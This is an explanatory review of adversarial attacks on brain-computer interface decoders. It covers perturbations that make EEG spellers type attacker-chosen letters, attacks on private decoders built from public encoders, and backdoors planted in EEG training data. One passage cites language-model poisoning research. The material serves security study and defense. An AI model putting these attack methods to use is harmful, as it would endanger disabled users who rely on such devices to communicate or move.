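# Adversarial attacks on neural decoders and the limits of adaptive defenses

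## How neural decoders work and what counts as an attack on one

A neural decoder is a program that maps recorded brain activity to an output such as a letter, a movement or a diagnosis. It is usually part of a brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that records from the brain and passes the result to a computer, a wheelchair or a medical device. Some decoders read electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Others read intracortical signals, which come from electrodes implanted in the cortex, close to single neurons.

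For a few users, the decoder is a main way to communicate with other people. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that takes away control of the muscles, who received intracortical electrodes in 2023. Without the decoder, he could type letter by letter with a head-controlled mouse at 6.3 words per minute. Most decoder research has aimed to make systems like his faster and more accurate under ordinary conditions. Security researchers instead ask how far someone trying to cause a wrong output could get, and what knowledge and access that person would need.

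### From electrode to output

*Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán et al., 2020) divides the operation of a brain-computer interface into five phases. The brain produces a signal, electrodes pick it up, hardware turns it into digital data, software works out what the user intended, and an application carries out the action. The user sees the result and the brain responds to it, so the process runs as a loop.

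The voltage at the electrode is tiny, so an amplifier first enlarges it. A digitizer (an analog-to-digital converter) then measures the voltage at regular intervals and records each measurement as a number. The most common type in neural recording chips has a resolution of 8 to 10 bits, according to Chen, Tarkhan and colleagues (2022), in *Recent Trends and Future Prospects of Neural Recording Circuits and Systems*, so it sorts voltages into 256 to 1,024 steps. Next, software removes unwanted frequencies and combines the channels to make the useful part of the signal stand out. It then computes features, a smaller set of numbers that summarize what matters for the task. The decoder turns these features into a score for each possible output, and the application acts on the highest-scoring one.

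An attacker could act at nearly every step, but the available defenses differ before and after the digitizer. Cryptography can protect digital data as it moves between components, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) point out in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* that there is no way to authenticate the analog measurement itself. A digital signature can prove that nobody has altered a recording since the digitizer produced it, but not that the recorded voltage came from a brain.

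After the signal is digitized, the points of attack look more familiar. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) lists the radio link to a phone or computer, the application software, the cloud servers that store and process recordings, and the decoder model with its training data. It also lists the systems that retrain models and send out updates, which matter more for brain signals than for most data because decoders need frequent adjustment. An attack can also start before the electrode if the user is responding to something on a screen. An attacker who controls the screen can change the brain activity itself, which the sensor then records accurately.

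### Scalp and cortex

Electrodes on the scalp and inside the brain record overlapping ranges of voltage. Chen and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.5 millivolts for EEG, which is recorded from the scalp, and 0.05 to 1 millivolt for spikes, the brief pulses of single neurons as recorded by an electrode just outside the cell. The methods differ mainly in the detail they capture. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* explains that fluid, membrane, bone and skin weaken EEG before it reaches the scalp, whereas intracortical arrays resolve single neurons at intervals below a millisecond. In the table that Chen and colleagues give, useful EEG stops at around 200 hertz, while spikes extend to 10 kilohertz.

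Channel counts differ too, and implants can have more channels than EEG. The public EEG recordings used in attack studies often have 64 channels, of which a decoder may use only a handful. The man in the BrainGate2 trial has four arrays of 64 electrodes, 256 in all. *Non-Linear Modeling and Precision Analysis Approach for Implantable Multi-Channel Neural Recording Systems* lists newer hardware with 384 channels (the Neuropixels 2.0 research probe) and 1,024 channels (Neuralink's system).

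Both kinds of signal drift, so the same intention produces a different recording a week later. A scalp cap must be fitted every day, and head or eye movements contaminate its recordings, as *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode* notes. Bagley and colleagues add time of day, medication, disease progression and changing contact between electrode and skin to the causes of drift. Implants do not need daily fitting, but pushing an array into the cortex damages the surrounding tissue, which *Comparison of Subdural and Intracortical Recordings of Somatosensory Evoked Responses* names as an obstacle to stable long-term recording. The usual remedy for both is recalibration, which updates the decoder to keep it working as the signals change. Some systems recalibrate themselves using their own outputs.

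Drift is an ordinary cause of poor decoder performance, so poor performance alone is not enough to show that a decoder is under attack.

Implants are harder to access physically than EEG headsets, whose electrodes and leads are exposed, but the difference is smaller than the word "implant" suggests. Bagley and colleagues expect signals to be harder to forge at an implanted sensor because it is close to the brain, and they expect the skull to weaken interference without stopping it. They also stress that any external equipment the implant communicates with adds its own weaknesses. In some research systems, that equipment includes the digitizer. *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex* describes two participants with electrode arrays on the surface of the brain. A connector through the skin carried their signals to an external unit, which digitized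 them. The signals therefore left the body before they were digitized, at a stage where nobody can authenticate them.

### Three EEG tasks

Most published attacks concern three tasks, two of which involve spelling. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes both spelling tasks in detail.

A P300 speller shows a grid of 36 characters and lights up its rows and columns in random order while the user looks at one character. The user's EEG voltage rises about 300 milliseconds after a rare event they have been waiting for, such as a flash of that character, and this rise is called the P300. The decoder judges whether each flash produced a P300, and the speller picks the character at the intersection of the row and column that most likely did. Single responses are hard to see in the noise, so the speller repeats the flashes. With the 15 repeats in the recordings that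 Zhang and colleagues used, one character took 31.5 seconds.

The second speller relies on the steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP). All its characters flicker at once, each at its own rate. When someone stares at one character, their visual system produces a rhythm at the same rate, and the decoder selects the character whose flicker best matches the rhythm in the EEG. This is much faster because the speller does not have to flash rows and columns one at a time.

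In motor imagery, the user imagines moving a hand or the feet, without needing a flickering target. Activity then changes over the part of the brain that controls the limb, which for a hand is in the opposite hemisphere. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) mentions wheelchair control and the recovery of hand function after a stroke as uses.

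The consequences of an error differ across these tasks. The user can see a wrong letter and often delete it, although a person with no other means of communication may be unable to explain that it was wrong. The user has less time to correct a wheelchair that turns the wrong way.

### Kinds of attack

Machine-learning researchers classify attacks by when they occur. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the standard definitions. **Evasion** happens after training. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters an input so that it still resembles the original but produces a different output. The alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. **Poisoning** happens during training, when the attacker controls some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code.

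Some poisoning makes a model worse overall, while a backdoor leaves it working normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and then makes it give the output the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that requires control over both training data, to plant the backdoor, and a later input, to trigger it. Ordinary accuracy tests do not contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them.

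**Spoofing** means feeding a system forged, altered or replayed signals that it accepts as genuine. The forgery can be biologically crude because, as Bagley and colleagues put it, a synthetic signal only has to reproduce the features that the target system extracts. **Signal injection** means adding a false signal at the sensor, before the recording is digitized. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) distinguishes in-band from out-of-band injection. In-band injection uses the kind of signal the sensor is built to measure, such as light from a bright lamp aimed at a light sensor. Out-of-band injection exploits a hardware flaw that lets another kind of energy affect the reading. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out that holding a flame to a thermometer is not out-of-band injection, because the thermometer really is hot.

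These four terms can overlap, because evasion and poisoning describe what happens to the model, while spoofing and signal injection describe how a signal arrives. For example, an injected signal that makes a trained decoder err is also an evasion attack. Other attacks bypass the decoder. Someone who rewrites a device's firmware, the built-in software that runs its hardware, can change what the device does no matter how accurately the decoder reads the brain.

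### Goal, knowledge and access

"The attack succeeded" means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can reach.

Vassilev and colleagues group attackers' goals into violations of integrity (the system gives wrong results), availability (it stops working when someone needs it) and privacy (it leaks information). López Bernal and colleagues add the user's physical and psychological safety, which is essential for a medical device. Attacks on integrity can be non-targeted or targeted, which affects how to read their success rates. A non-targeted attack on a 36-character speller succeeds if it produces any of the 35 wrong characters, while a targeted attack must produce the one the attacker picked. A 90 percent success rate is therefore a much stronger result for a targeted attack.

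An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about it, to black-box, where the attacker knows none of its internals. Grey-box cases lie between, for example when the attacker has some of the training data. White-box tests measure the worst case, and Wu and colleagues mention insiders as people who might have that much knowledge. These tests also cover adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defense and designs the attack against it. For the black-box case, Wu and colleagues imagine someone who buys a commercial BCI and experiments with it. This person can record many inputs and outputs, train a substitute model on them and look for perturbations that fool the substitute. These perturbations often fool the original too, a property known as transferability, so keeping a model secret is a weak defense.

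Access is where EEG attacks have been least realistic. Wu and colleagues list four constraints on the early ones:

- The attacker had to compute a new perturbation for every trial, meaning every separate stretch of EEG that the decoder judges.
- Each channel needed its own perturbation.
- The calculation required the complete trial, which exists only once the moment for altering it has gone.
- The attacker had to know exactly when the trial began.

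Later attacks relaxed some or all of these assumptions. A more basic doubt is about where the perturbation enters. The first EEG studies inserted it between the signal processing and the decoder, inside the user's own system. An attacker with that much control could often skip the perturbation and overwrite the output. Wu and colleagues reply that attackers can get this access, since other researchers had intercepted and modified the Bluetooth data of a consumer headset. That answers only part of the doubt, because data on a radio link has usually not yet passed through the software's filters, and a perturbation designed for the filtered signal may not survive them.

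### Why a designed change works where noise does not

A decoder that copes with the noise in EEG can still make errors when some small changes are made to its input. To see why, suppose a simple decoder multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, w·x. If the score is above a threshold, the decoder reports a P300.

The P300 recordings that Zhang and colleagues used have 64 channels and 240 samples per second, and the decoder looks at 600 milliseconds after each flash. That makes 144 time samples per channel and 64 × 144 = 9,216 values. Let every weight be 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and let the attacker move each value by no more than 0.01. The attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers the rest, so that every product pushes the score the same way:

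9,216 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.92

Now let chance decide the direction of each move. The individual pushes are as large as before, 0.0001 each, but about half of them go up and half go down. On average they cancel. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of values:

√9,216 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 96 × 0.0001 = 0.0096

The designed change moves the score 96 times as far as random noise typically does, although it alters no single value by more than the noise does. If a clean trial scores 0.5 above the threshold, the designed change flips the decision, whereas random noise would need a fluctuation 52 times its typical size to do so.

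Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced this argument for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They also tested whether training on noise would help. A network trained on randomly altered handwritten digits still misread 86 to 90 percent of adversarial ones, about the same as the 89 percent for a network without such training. In EEG, Zhang and colleagues found that random noise with the same energy as their adversarial perturbations barely changed the P300 speller's accuracy.

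The toy example uses equal weights for simplicity. With unequal weights and the same cap on every value, the advantage falls below 96. If the cap applies instead to the total energy of the change, the advantage returns to about the square root of the number of values whatever the weights are, because the attacker can make larger changes where the weights are large. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this square-root result for linear classifiers, up to constants and with high probability, and extended it to classifiers whose decision boundary curves only slightly. They also showed that an attacker who can make changes only within a randomly chosen 1 percent of the dimensions needs a perturbation about ten times the smallest possible one, which may still be small enough to escape notice.

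*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a deep network behaves linearly around an input and found that it does not. The adversarial direction was more non-linear than a random one, so the linear account cannot fully explain why deep networks fail. The square-root result depends on a weaker condition, the flatness of the decision boundary, and Fawzi and colleagues found that their estimates fitted the image networks of the time well. For EEG, the example is best used to explain why many small coordinated changes add up, not to predict how any particular decoder will behave. The speller that Zhang and colleagues attacked, for instance, did not apply a linear score to raw voltages.

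### Reading decibels

Studies usually state the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-perturbation ratio, the power of the genuine signal relative to that of the added change, in decibels. The formula is 10 × log₁₀(signal power / perturbation power), so a higher number means a smaller change. Power goes with the square of amplitude, and the two shares differ a good deal:

| Ratio | Perturbation's share of signal power | Perturbation's share of signal amplitude |
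|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 1% | 10% |
| 25 dB | 0.32% | 5.6% |

For an EEG signal of 50 microvolts, the perturbation would be 5 microvolts at 20 decibels and about 2.8 at 25. Chen and colleagues set 10 microvolts as the upper limit for the noise a recording channel should add, so perturbations of this size can be within the equipment noise that engineers tolerate. In the linear example, if each channel has a typical amplitude of 1, a perturbation of 0.01 corresponds to 40 decibels.

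The ratio is an average, so it depends on the period it covers. A short, strong pulse looks small when its power is averaged over a long trial, which is why Zhang and colleagues gave one figure for the altered periods and another for the whole trial. A high ratio also does not prove that a change is undetectable, because software that looks for its particular shape may find it even if people cannot see it in a plot.

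### Five grades of evidence

Findings about attacks on decoders and medical devices range from a calculation on a laptop to an injured patient. Five grades keep them apart.

1. **Simulation on stored data.** Researchers alter old recordings in software and run the decoder on them. This can expose a weakness in the model. It leaves open whether anyone could deliver the change in time, and the user, who is no longer there, cannot notice or compensate. The speller experiment by Zhang and colleagues belongs here.
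2. **Bench test.** Researchers attack real hardware with no person connected to it. Delivery now becomes part of the test.
3. **Live test on a person.** A volunteer uses the system during the attack, with real noise, real movement and the chance to react to wrong outputs.
4. **Flaw in a marketed device.** A researcher, manufacturer or government agency confirms a vulnerability in a product that people can buy or that doctors prescribe. Real users are exposed, whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw.
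5. **Known harm to a patient.** Someone has traced an injury or a failed treatment to an attack.

A higher number means that a finding is closer to actual harm, not that the experiment was better. A careful simulation can show more about a decoder than a live demonstration with one volunteer, and the evidence for a grade 4 flaw may come entirely from bench work. For instance, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen report that low-power signals could make implantable cardiac devices withhold pacing or deliver shocks, but that all publicly known out-of-band attacks as of 2019 had taken place in laboratories.

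The fifth grade needs the most careful interpretation when no cases fall under it. A wrong letter looks the same whether noise or an attacker caused it, and an investigator can trace the cause only if the device has kept a record of the signal it received. Where devices keep no such record, the absence of known harm is weak evidence that no harm has occurred.

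## Small perturbations that changed what EEG spellers typed

The first published attack on EEG decoders did not involve typing. In *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, Zhang and Wu (2019) attacked three convolutional neural networks, which learn their own features from the recordings. The networks were tested on detecting a P300, detecting the brain's response to a mistake, and telling four imagined movements apart. One of them, a compact network called EEGNet, normally classified 82 percent of P300 trials correctly. A white-box attack reduced this to 19 percent, while random changes of the same size left it at 82. This is far worse than guessing between two answers, so the attack mostly reversed the network's decisions. The signal-to-perturbation ratios were 20 to 26 decibels.

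This left two reasons to doubt that a real speller was at risk. The attack needed a complete trial to compute that trial's perturbation. It also worked poorly on older decoders, which compute features and classify them in separate steps. When Zhang and Wu tried their perturbations on an older design that had won a 2015 competition, its accuracy on averaged P300 responses fell from 96 percent to between 72 and 87, compared with 93 under random noise. Zhang and colleagues, who say such designs dominate practical spellers, addressed both doubts in the speller study posted in 2020.

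### How the two decoders choose a letter

For the P300 speller, Zhang and colleagues attacked the approach that had won in 2015. After each flash, the decoder mixes the 64 channels into 16 combinations that make a P300 stand out. It measures how these combinations vary together and how closely they follow the average response in the training data. A logistic regression turns these measurements into a probability that the flash produced a P300. The speller combines the results of repeated flashes by vote, so an attacker doesn't need to erase the genuine P300 as long as a different row and column win.

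The SSVEP decoder needs no training. For each of its 40 characters it has a reference, Y_f, made of pure waves at that character's flicker rate f and at multiples of it. It compares every reference with X, which is 1.25 seconds of EEG from nine electrodes toward the back of the head. A method called canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted mix of electrodes and the weighted mix of waves that match best. The correlation between the two mixes is the score ρ(X, Y_f), and the speller types the character with the highest score:

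f* = arg max ρ(X, Y_f)

Neighboring flicker rates are only 0.2 hertz apart. The attack succeeds if it raises the score of the character the attacker chose above that of the character the user is looking at. In one example from the study, the user looked at Y and the speller typed N.

### Two P300 users and eight patients

The main P300 test used public recordings of two people, each with 85 characters for training and 100 for testing. The researchers tried to make the speller type each of the 36 characters in turn, whatever the user had intended. They measured how often it typed the user's character and how often it typed the attacker's (the attack success rate).

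| User | Flashes per row or column | Correct, no attack | Correct, random noise | Correct, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 64% | 65% | 7% | 83% |
| A | 15 | 91% | 92% | 4% | 95% |
| B | 5 | 79% | 79% | 11% | 71% |
| B | 15 | 93% | 91% | 5% | 91% |

Even a perfect attack would leave about 3 percent of the user's letters correct, because one time in 36 the user happens to want the attacker's character. Accuracy for users A and B was close to that minimum. With five flashes, the speller typed the attacker's choice for user A more reliably than it had typed A's own choice without an attack.

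The extra flashes are meant to make the speller more reliable, but here they helped the attacker. Ordinary noise differs from flash to flash and tends to cancel out in the vote, but the perturbation is the same every time, and each repeat gives the attacker another chance to add it. Zhang and Wu found something similar in 2019, when averaging ten responses failed to protect their networks.

During the altered periods, the signal-to-perturbation ratio was 21.0 decibels for user A and 25.6 for user B, which means the perturbation's amplitude was about 9 and 5 percent of the signal's. Over the whole trial, the ratios were 25.9 and 30.5 decibels. Zhang and colleagues plotted the recordings before and after the attack as single trials, averages and frequency maps, and could see almost no difference. They concluded that the perturbation "may be undetectable", but they tested this only by eye.

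The figure of more than 90 percent comes from two people. The article adds that the experiments also succeeded on recordings from eight patients with ALS, but the attack success rates in its supplement are much more mixed: 100, 96, 86, 74, 44, 22, 17 and 3 percent, an average of 55. For half of these patients, who are the people who depend most on spellers, the attack failed more often than it worked. The patient at 3 percent still typed 98 percent of letters correctly under attack. Accuracy without an attack does not explain these differences, since the patients at 96 and 3 percent both made no errors when there was no attack. The individual figures are rough because each patient had only 14 test characters.

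### Eight of 35 SSVEP users

The SSVEP recordings came from 35 people, and Zhang and colleagues used the eight with the best accuracy. For each person they prepared 40 perturbations, one per character, and tested each on 200 trials. The ratios were close to 25 decibels. They then tried the same perturbations on filter-bank CCA, a newer decoder that scores several frequency bands separately and combines the results.

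| User | Correct, no attack (CCA) | Attack success rate (CCA) | Attack success rate (filter-bank CCA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 58% | 92% |
| 4 | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| 12 | 90% | 75% | 97% |
| 22 | 82% | 91% | 99% |
| 25 | 90% | 17% | 90% |
| 26 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 34 | 80% | 100% | 98% |

On the original decoder, the attack worked 70 to 100 percent of the time for six of the eight users. It was less successful for users 3 and 25, which the researchers attributed to individual differences. That explanation is incomplete, because the attack worked 92 and 90 percent of the time on the same two users' recordings with a different decoder (last column). Their resistance therefore depended on the combination of person and decoder. A manufacturer could not identify "resistant" users and assume they would stay safe after a software update.

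For this speller, the comparison with random noise depends on the kind of noise. Broadband noise, which spreads its energy over many frequencies, had little effect, with user 26 dropping from 90 to 88 percent correct. At the same strength, a rhythm picked at random from the speller's flicker rates did more damage and left the eight users with between 48 and 84 percent correct, as one would expect of a decoder that looks for rhythms. An attacker cannot use a random rhythm to choose the letter, but part of the weakness comes from the decoder's sensitivity to any rhythmic interference.

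### Why the perturbation had to be ready in advance

An attacker can study a still image before altering it, but EEG arrives as a stream, and the decoder processes each segment as soon as it is complete. Zhang and colleagues compare this with a voice command. Earlier methods recorded the whole command before calculating the change that would make a computer misrecognize it, but by then the phone had already received the original. The 2019 attack on EEG networks likewise could not calculate its change before the decoder received the original signal.

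In the speller study, the researchers computed each perturbation from earlier recordings and then kept it fixed. They could add it from the start of a new trial, before the rest of the signal had been recorded, which made this a harder test than the one in 2019. The high success rates matter because they show that the same small change repeatedly caused the decoders to make the same error.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, applied the same idea to the three neural networks from the first attack. Their universal perturbation, a single change that works on almost any input, reduced EEGNet's accuracy on P300 trials from 81 to 17 percent. Unlike in the reversal of 2019, accuracy fell this far because the network labeled nearly every trial a P300, while most flashes in a P300 test produce none. Its balanced accuracy,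 the average of the accuracy on each class, was 50 percent, the same as guessing.

Liu and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on recordings from people whose data were not used to train the network. In 23 of 24 combinations of network and chosen answer, the network gave that answer on more than 88 percent of trials. These tasks had only two or four possible answers, so the results are not directly comparable with those for a speller with 36. The perturbations were also somewhat stronger, with ratios of about 18 to 23 decibels in the non-targeted tests. Random noise sometimes reduced accuracy too. On motor imagery, noise with the same maximum amplitude as the attack lowered EEGNet's accuracy from 61 to 47 percent, compared with 25 percent under attack.

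### Four practical constraints

The four constraints that Wu and colleagues identified in early attacks explain what these studies gained. Their names for them are trial specificity (a new perturbation for every trial), channel specificity (a different one for every channel), non-causality (needing the complete trial first) and synchronization (knowing exactly when it starts). Channel specificity is no obstacle for software, but interference from outside the body tends to reach many electrodes at once. In their review, Wu and colleagues rate the three attacks as follows:

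| Constraint | Zhang and Wu | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial specificity | Remains | Removed | Removed |
| Channel specificity | Remains | Remains | Partly removed |
| Non-causality | Remains | Removed | Removed |
| Synchronization | Remains | Remains | Partly removed |

The "partly removed" entries refer to simplified versions of the attack that worked less well. When Liu and colleagues applied the same change to every channel, EEGNet's P300 accuracy fell only to 47 percent, and on motor imagery one of the other networks kept its accuracy of 74 percent. They also tried small patches that can go anywhere in a trial, so the attacker doesn't need to know when the trial starts or how many channels it has. Smaller patches were less effective.

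The attack on the P300 speller depended on close synchronization, and a short delay ruined it, while the attack on the SSVEP speller tolerated delay fairly well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding a P300 speller's timing could give it some protection, though they expect attackers may find a way around this.

Wu and colleagues credit two later attacks with removing all four constraints. One targets SSVEP spellers and succeeds almost every time, and the other plants a trigger in the training data. Dongrui Wu co-wrote the review and the papers on all three attacks in the table, so these ratings are a research group's assessment of its own progress. The recordings used in the speller study and its code are public, so others can check the results.

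### What the speller attack assumed

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that tiny perturbations can make spellers "spell anything the attacker wants". This fairly describes the results on recordings from the two P300 users and most of the SSVEP users. But it leaves out much about spellers in use, including some things the four constraints do not cover.

Because the researchers used stored recordings, no user could react to a wrong letter. Zhang and colleagues expect that a user who kept getting wrong letters would stop using the speller. They worry that if this user had no other way to communicate, a doctor might take the silence to mean that the patient cannot communicate at all. An attacker could also interfere only at a critical moment, which would give the user less chance to notice a pattern, but the study tested neither situation.

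The attack also assumed knowledge of the decoder and recordings from the particular user, and the recordings mattered more. When the P300 perturbations were used on a different decoder, their average success rate for the eight ALS patients fell from 55 to 38 percent. Perturbations made for one patient almost never worked on another. For this speller, keeping a user's training recordings private would probably protect more than keeping the decoder secret. The SSVEP perturbations, however, usually worked on other people, perhaps because that decoder compares everyone's EEG with the same set of waves.

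Finally, the attacker needs access to the data stream. The P300 attack is especially demanding because rows and columns flash in random order, and the attacker has to know which one is flashing at each moment. Someone with that much access could often overwrite the output instead, but a perturbation is easier to hide. A technician checking the stored EEG later would find what looked like a normal recording and an ordinary decoding mistake, whereas a letter that didn't match the decoder's output would point to tampering. The study included no hardware tests, which would be needed to find out whether outside interference could deliver a suitable perturbation without access to the software.

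### Public encoders and private decoders

All these attacks start from a decoder trained for one task. Many newer systems take two steps to build. First, a developer trains an encoder on large collections of recordings and publishes it. The encoder is a network that turns EEG into general-purpose features. A hospital or company then adapts it to its own task and keeps the result private. These encoders are much larger than the networks of 2019. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives 4.9 million parameters for CBraMod and 5.8 million for LaBraM, compared with about 1,000 for EEGNet.

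In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) asked whether someone who knows only a model's public encoder can attack its private decoder. Their attacker knows the encoder completely and has a small set of labeled recordings for the same task, 20 per class in the main experiments, but cannot see the decoder or send it inputs. This is stricter than the usual black-box setting, in which the attacker can observe the decoder's outputs.

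The tasks were motor imagery, emotion recognition and seizure detection, and none involved a speller. Across 36 combinations of task, encoder, type of adaptation and test method, the non-targeted attack lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 22.9 percentage points, from 60.4 to 37.5 percent. An earlier method that ignores the task lowered it by 5.9 points. The attack caused errors in 44 percent of the trials that the decoders had classified correctly, compared with 8 percent for random noise.

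The attack's effect depended heavily on how the private owner had adapted the public encoder. Decoders that kept the encoder unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top lost 31.8 points on average, while those whose owners had retrained the whole network lost 14.0. At the extremes, one motor imagery decoder with an unchanged encoder dropped from 54 to 2 percent, while a fully retrained seizure detector dropped only from 64 to 61. Retraining reduced the problem but did not remove it, and it was not designed as a defense. Still, an owner who reuses a public encoder unchanged takes on more of its weaknesses.

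In the main experiments, the attacker's labeled examples came from the same dataset as the private decoder's training data, though from separate trials. Because this helps the attacker, Cong and colleagues repeated the motor imagery test, this time giving the attacker 74 examples per class from one person in a different dataset, recorded with other equipment. The average loss was still 16.7 points.

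The attack lacks some of the advances made in the speller study. Cong and colleagues calculate each trial's perturbation from the complete trial and its correct label, so the method could not run on live EEG in this form. It also assumes that the attacker can alter the data before it reaches the decoder, and it was tested only in software. The three example attacks plotted had ratios of 20 decibels.

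Several of the decoders were weak before any attack. On patients not seen in training, the seizure detectors had a balanced accuracy of 54 to 68 percent, where guessing gives 50. Causing errors in such a detector is weaker evidence of danger to a working medical device than causing them in an accurate one. The better detectors in the study, which were trained and tested on the same patients and fully retrained, started at 82 and 86 percent and fell to 77 and 63 under attack.

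## Backdoors planted in EEG training data

The attacks on spellers worked best when the attacker had recordings from the person using the decoder. A backdoor doesn't need those recordings, but the attacker has to act both before a developer trains the decoder and while someone is using it. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first backdoor planted in an EEG decoder, and Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) published a revised version under the same title. Their backdoor is the training-data attack that removed all four practical constraints in the review by Wu and colleagues, who called it the most practical attack on a BCI to date.

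### Two stages

In the first stage, the attacker adds a fixed pattern, the trigger, to a small number of EEG trials and gives them all the same label, whatever the person was doing. A developer mixes these trials with genuine ones and trains a decoder as usual. The decoder learns the real task but also learns to associate the trigger with the attacker's label. In the second stage, the attacker adds the trigger to a user's EEG, and the decoder outputs that label.

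Genuine recordings don't contain the trigger, so the decoder can learn the backdoor and still classify them correctly. Ordinary accuracy tests therefore miss the backdoor. Inspecting the recordings may not help either. Meng and colleagues point out that people can't easily tell by eye whether an EEG signal is valid, and that users of a dataset rarely look at the raw signals.

It is enough for the attacker to know the data format, the typical signal strength and what the labels mean, and to have some recordings similar to the genuine training data. The attacker doesn't need to see that data or know which decoder the developer will choose.

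### What Meng and colleagues measured

The 2020 version used three public EEG datasets: recordings of 16 people responding to a speller's mistakes, recordings of 14 people imagining movements of the right hand or both feet, and P300 recordings from eight people, four of them disabled. The researchers contaminated trials from one person, trained the decoder on these and on clean trials from others, and tested it on someone whose data was not used in training. They added about one contaminated trial for every ten clean ones.

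The table compares EEGNet with the older two-step designs at the middle of three trigger strengths. "Attack success" is the share of trials from other classes that the decoder assigned the attacker's label when the trigger was present.

| Task | Decoder | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, contaminated training | Attack success, clean training | Attack success, contaminated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
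| Error response | EEGNet | 65.5% | 65.5% | 5% | 77% |
| Error response | Older design | 64.8% | 66.5% | 6% | 87% |
| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 63.0% | 61.7% | 2% | 56% |
| Motor imagery | Older design | 54.2% | 50.4% | 1% | 20% |
| P300 | EEGNet | 66.7% | 66.4% | 1% | 98% |
| P300 | Older design | 63.8% | 60.2% | 7% | 99% |

The trigger had little effect on these decoders when they were trained on clean data, so the contaminated data created the weakness. The perturbations used against spellers instead exploited weaknesses that the decoders already had.

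EEGNet's accuracy barely changed in this case, but some backdoors were easier to notice. With the weakest trigger on the P300 task, its accuracy fell from 67 to 56 percent, and the attack worked only 6 percent of the time. The trigger was probably too faint for the network to learn, so the contaminated trials had the same effect as ordinary labeling mistakes.

None of these decoders was very accurate to begin with. In the P300 task, only one image in six was the target, so a decoder that always answered "no P300" would have been right about 83 percent of the time. The 2023 version switched to balanced accuracy, which avoids this problem. Backdoors also work on more accurate decoders. *Spatialspectral-Backdoor* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported an average attack success rate of 97 percent on public competition datasets, with 85 percent accuracy on clean trials.

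For the 2023 version, Meng and colleagues halved the share of contaminated trials to 5 percent and replaced the motor imagery data with recordings of nine people imagining four movements. When they varied the share, about 4 percent was generally enough for an average attack success rate of 60 percent on error responses and motor imagery. On the P300 task, 1 percent, or about 70 trials, gave 80 percent. The attack still worked when the attacker did not know when a trial began, and most standard methods of cleaning EEG had little effect on it.

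All these results come from simulations on stored data. Meng and colleagues suggest that electromagnetic interference near the electrodes could deliver the trigger, much as power lines add a hum to EEG, but in 2023 they still listed this as future work.

### Why EEG is exposed

Recording labeled EEG is expensive, and a new user normally needs a calibration session before a decoder works well. Developers shorten or skip this session by training on other people's recordings, a method called transfer learning. Contaminated recordings can therefore end up in the decoder's training data. Bagley and colleagues add that developers without a background in neuroscience have a strong incentive to use public datasets, which come with no guarantee of integrity.

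The public datasets are small, and researchers use the same few repeatedly. The 2023 version and the study of active poisoning described below both use P300 recordings from eight people, error responses from 16 and motor imagery from nine. Shared data make results easier to compare, but one contaminated dataset could affect many laboratories.

Larger datasets may not prevent backdoors. Bagley and colleagues cite research on language models in which the number of contaminated samples an attacker needed stayed nearly constant as the training data grew. They advise developers of large models for brain data to assume the same until someone shows otherwise. This advice is a precaution, since the cited research did not involve EEG.

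The risk also remains when recordings are kept private. In federated learning, several hospitals can train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of patients' data. Bagley and colleagues warn that a malicious participant can plant a backdoor through its updates, which are hard to distinguish from the normal variation between hospitals.

The SSVEP decoder that Zhang and colleagues attacked needs no training, so it has no training data to contaminate. A decoder trained only on its own user's recordings is safe from contaminated public datasets, but someone inside the clinic could still tamper with those recordings.

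### Choosing which trials to contaminate

Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Active Poisoning*, tested backdoors that enter through transfer learning. They contaminated 5 percent of the trials in other people's recordings, then trained a decoder for a new user whose own data were clean. In one motor imagery dataset, 5 percent was about 58 of 1,152 trials. They compared choosing trials at random with six methods designed to find the trials that would plant the backdoor most effectively.

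Random selection gave an attack success rate of 83.2 percent for EEGNet on the P300 task, and the best method gave 94.3 percent, with about two thirds fewer failures. Balanced accuracy was 61.4 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for a decoder trained on clean data. The researchers counted only trials that the decoder classified correctly without the trigger, so its ordinary mistakes did not inflate the success rate. But 94.3 percent is the best of six results, and one of the other methods did slightly worse than random selection.

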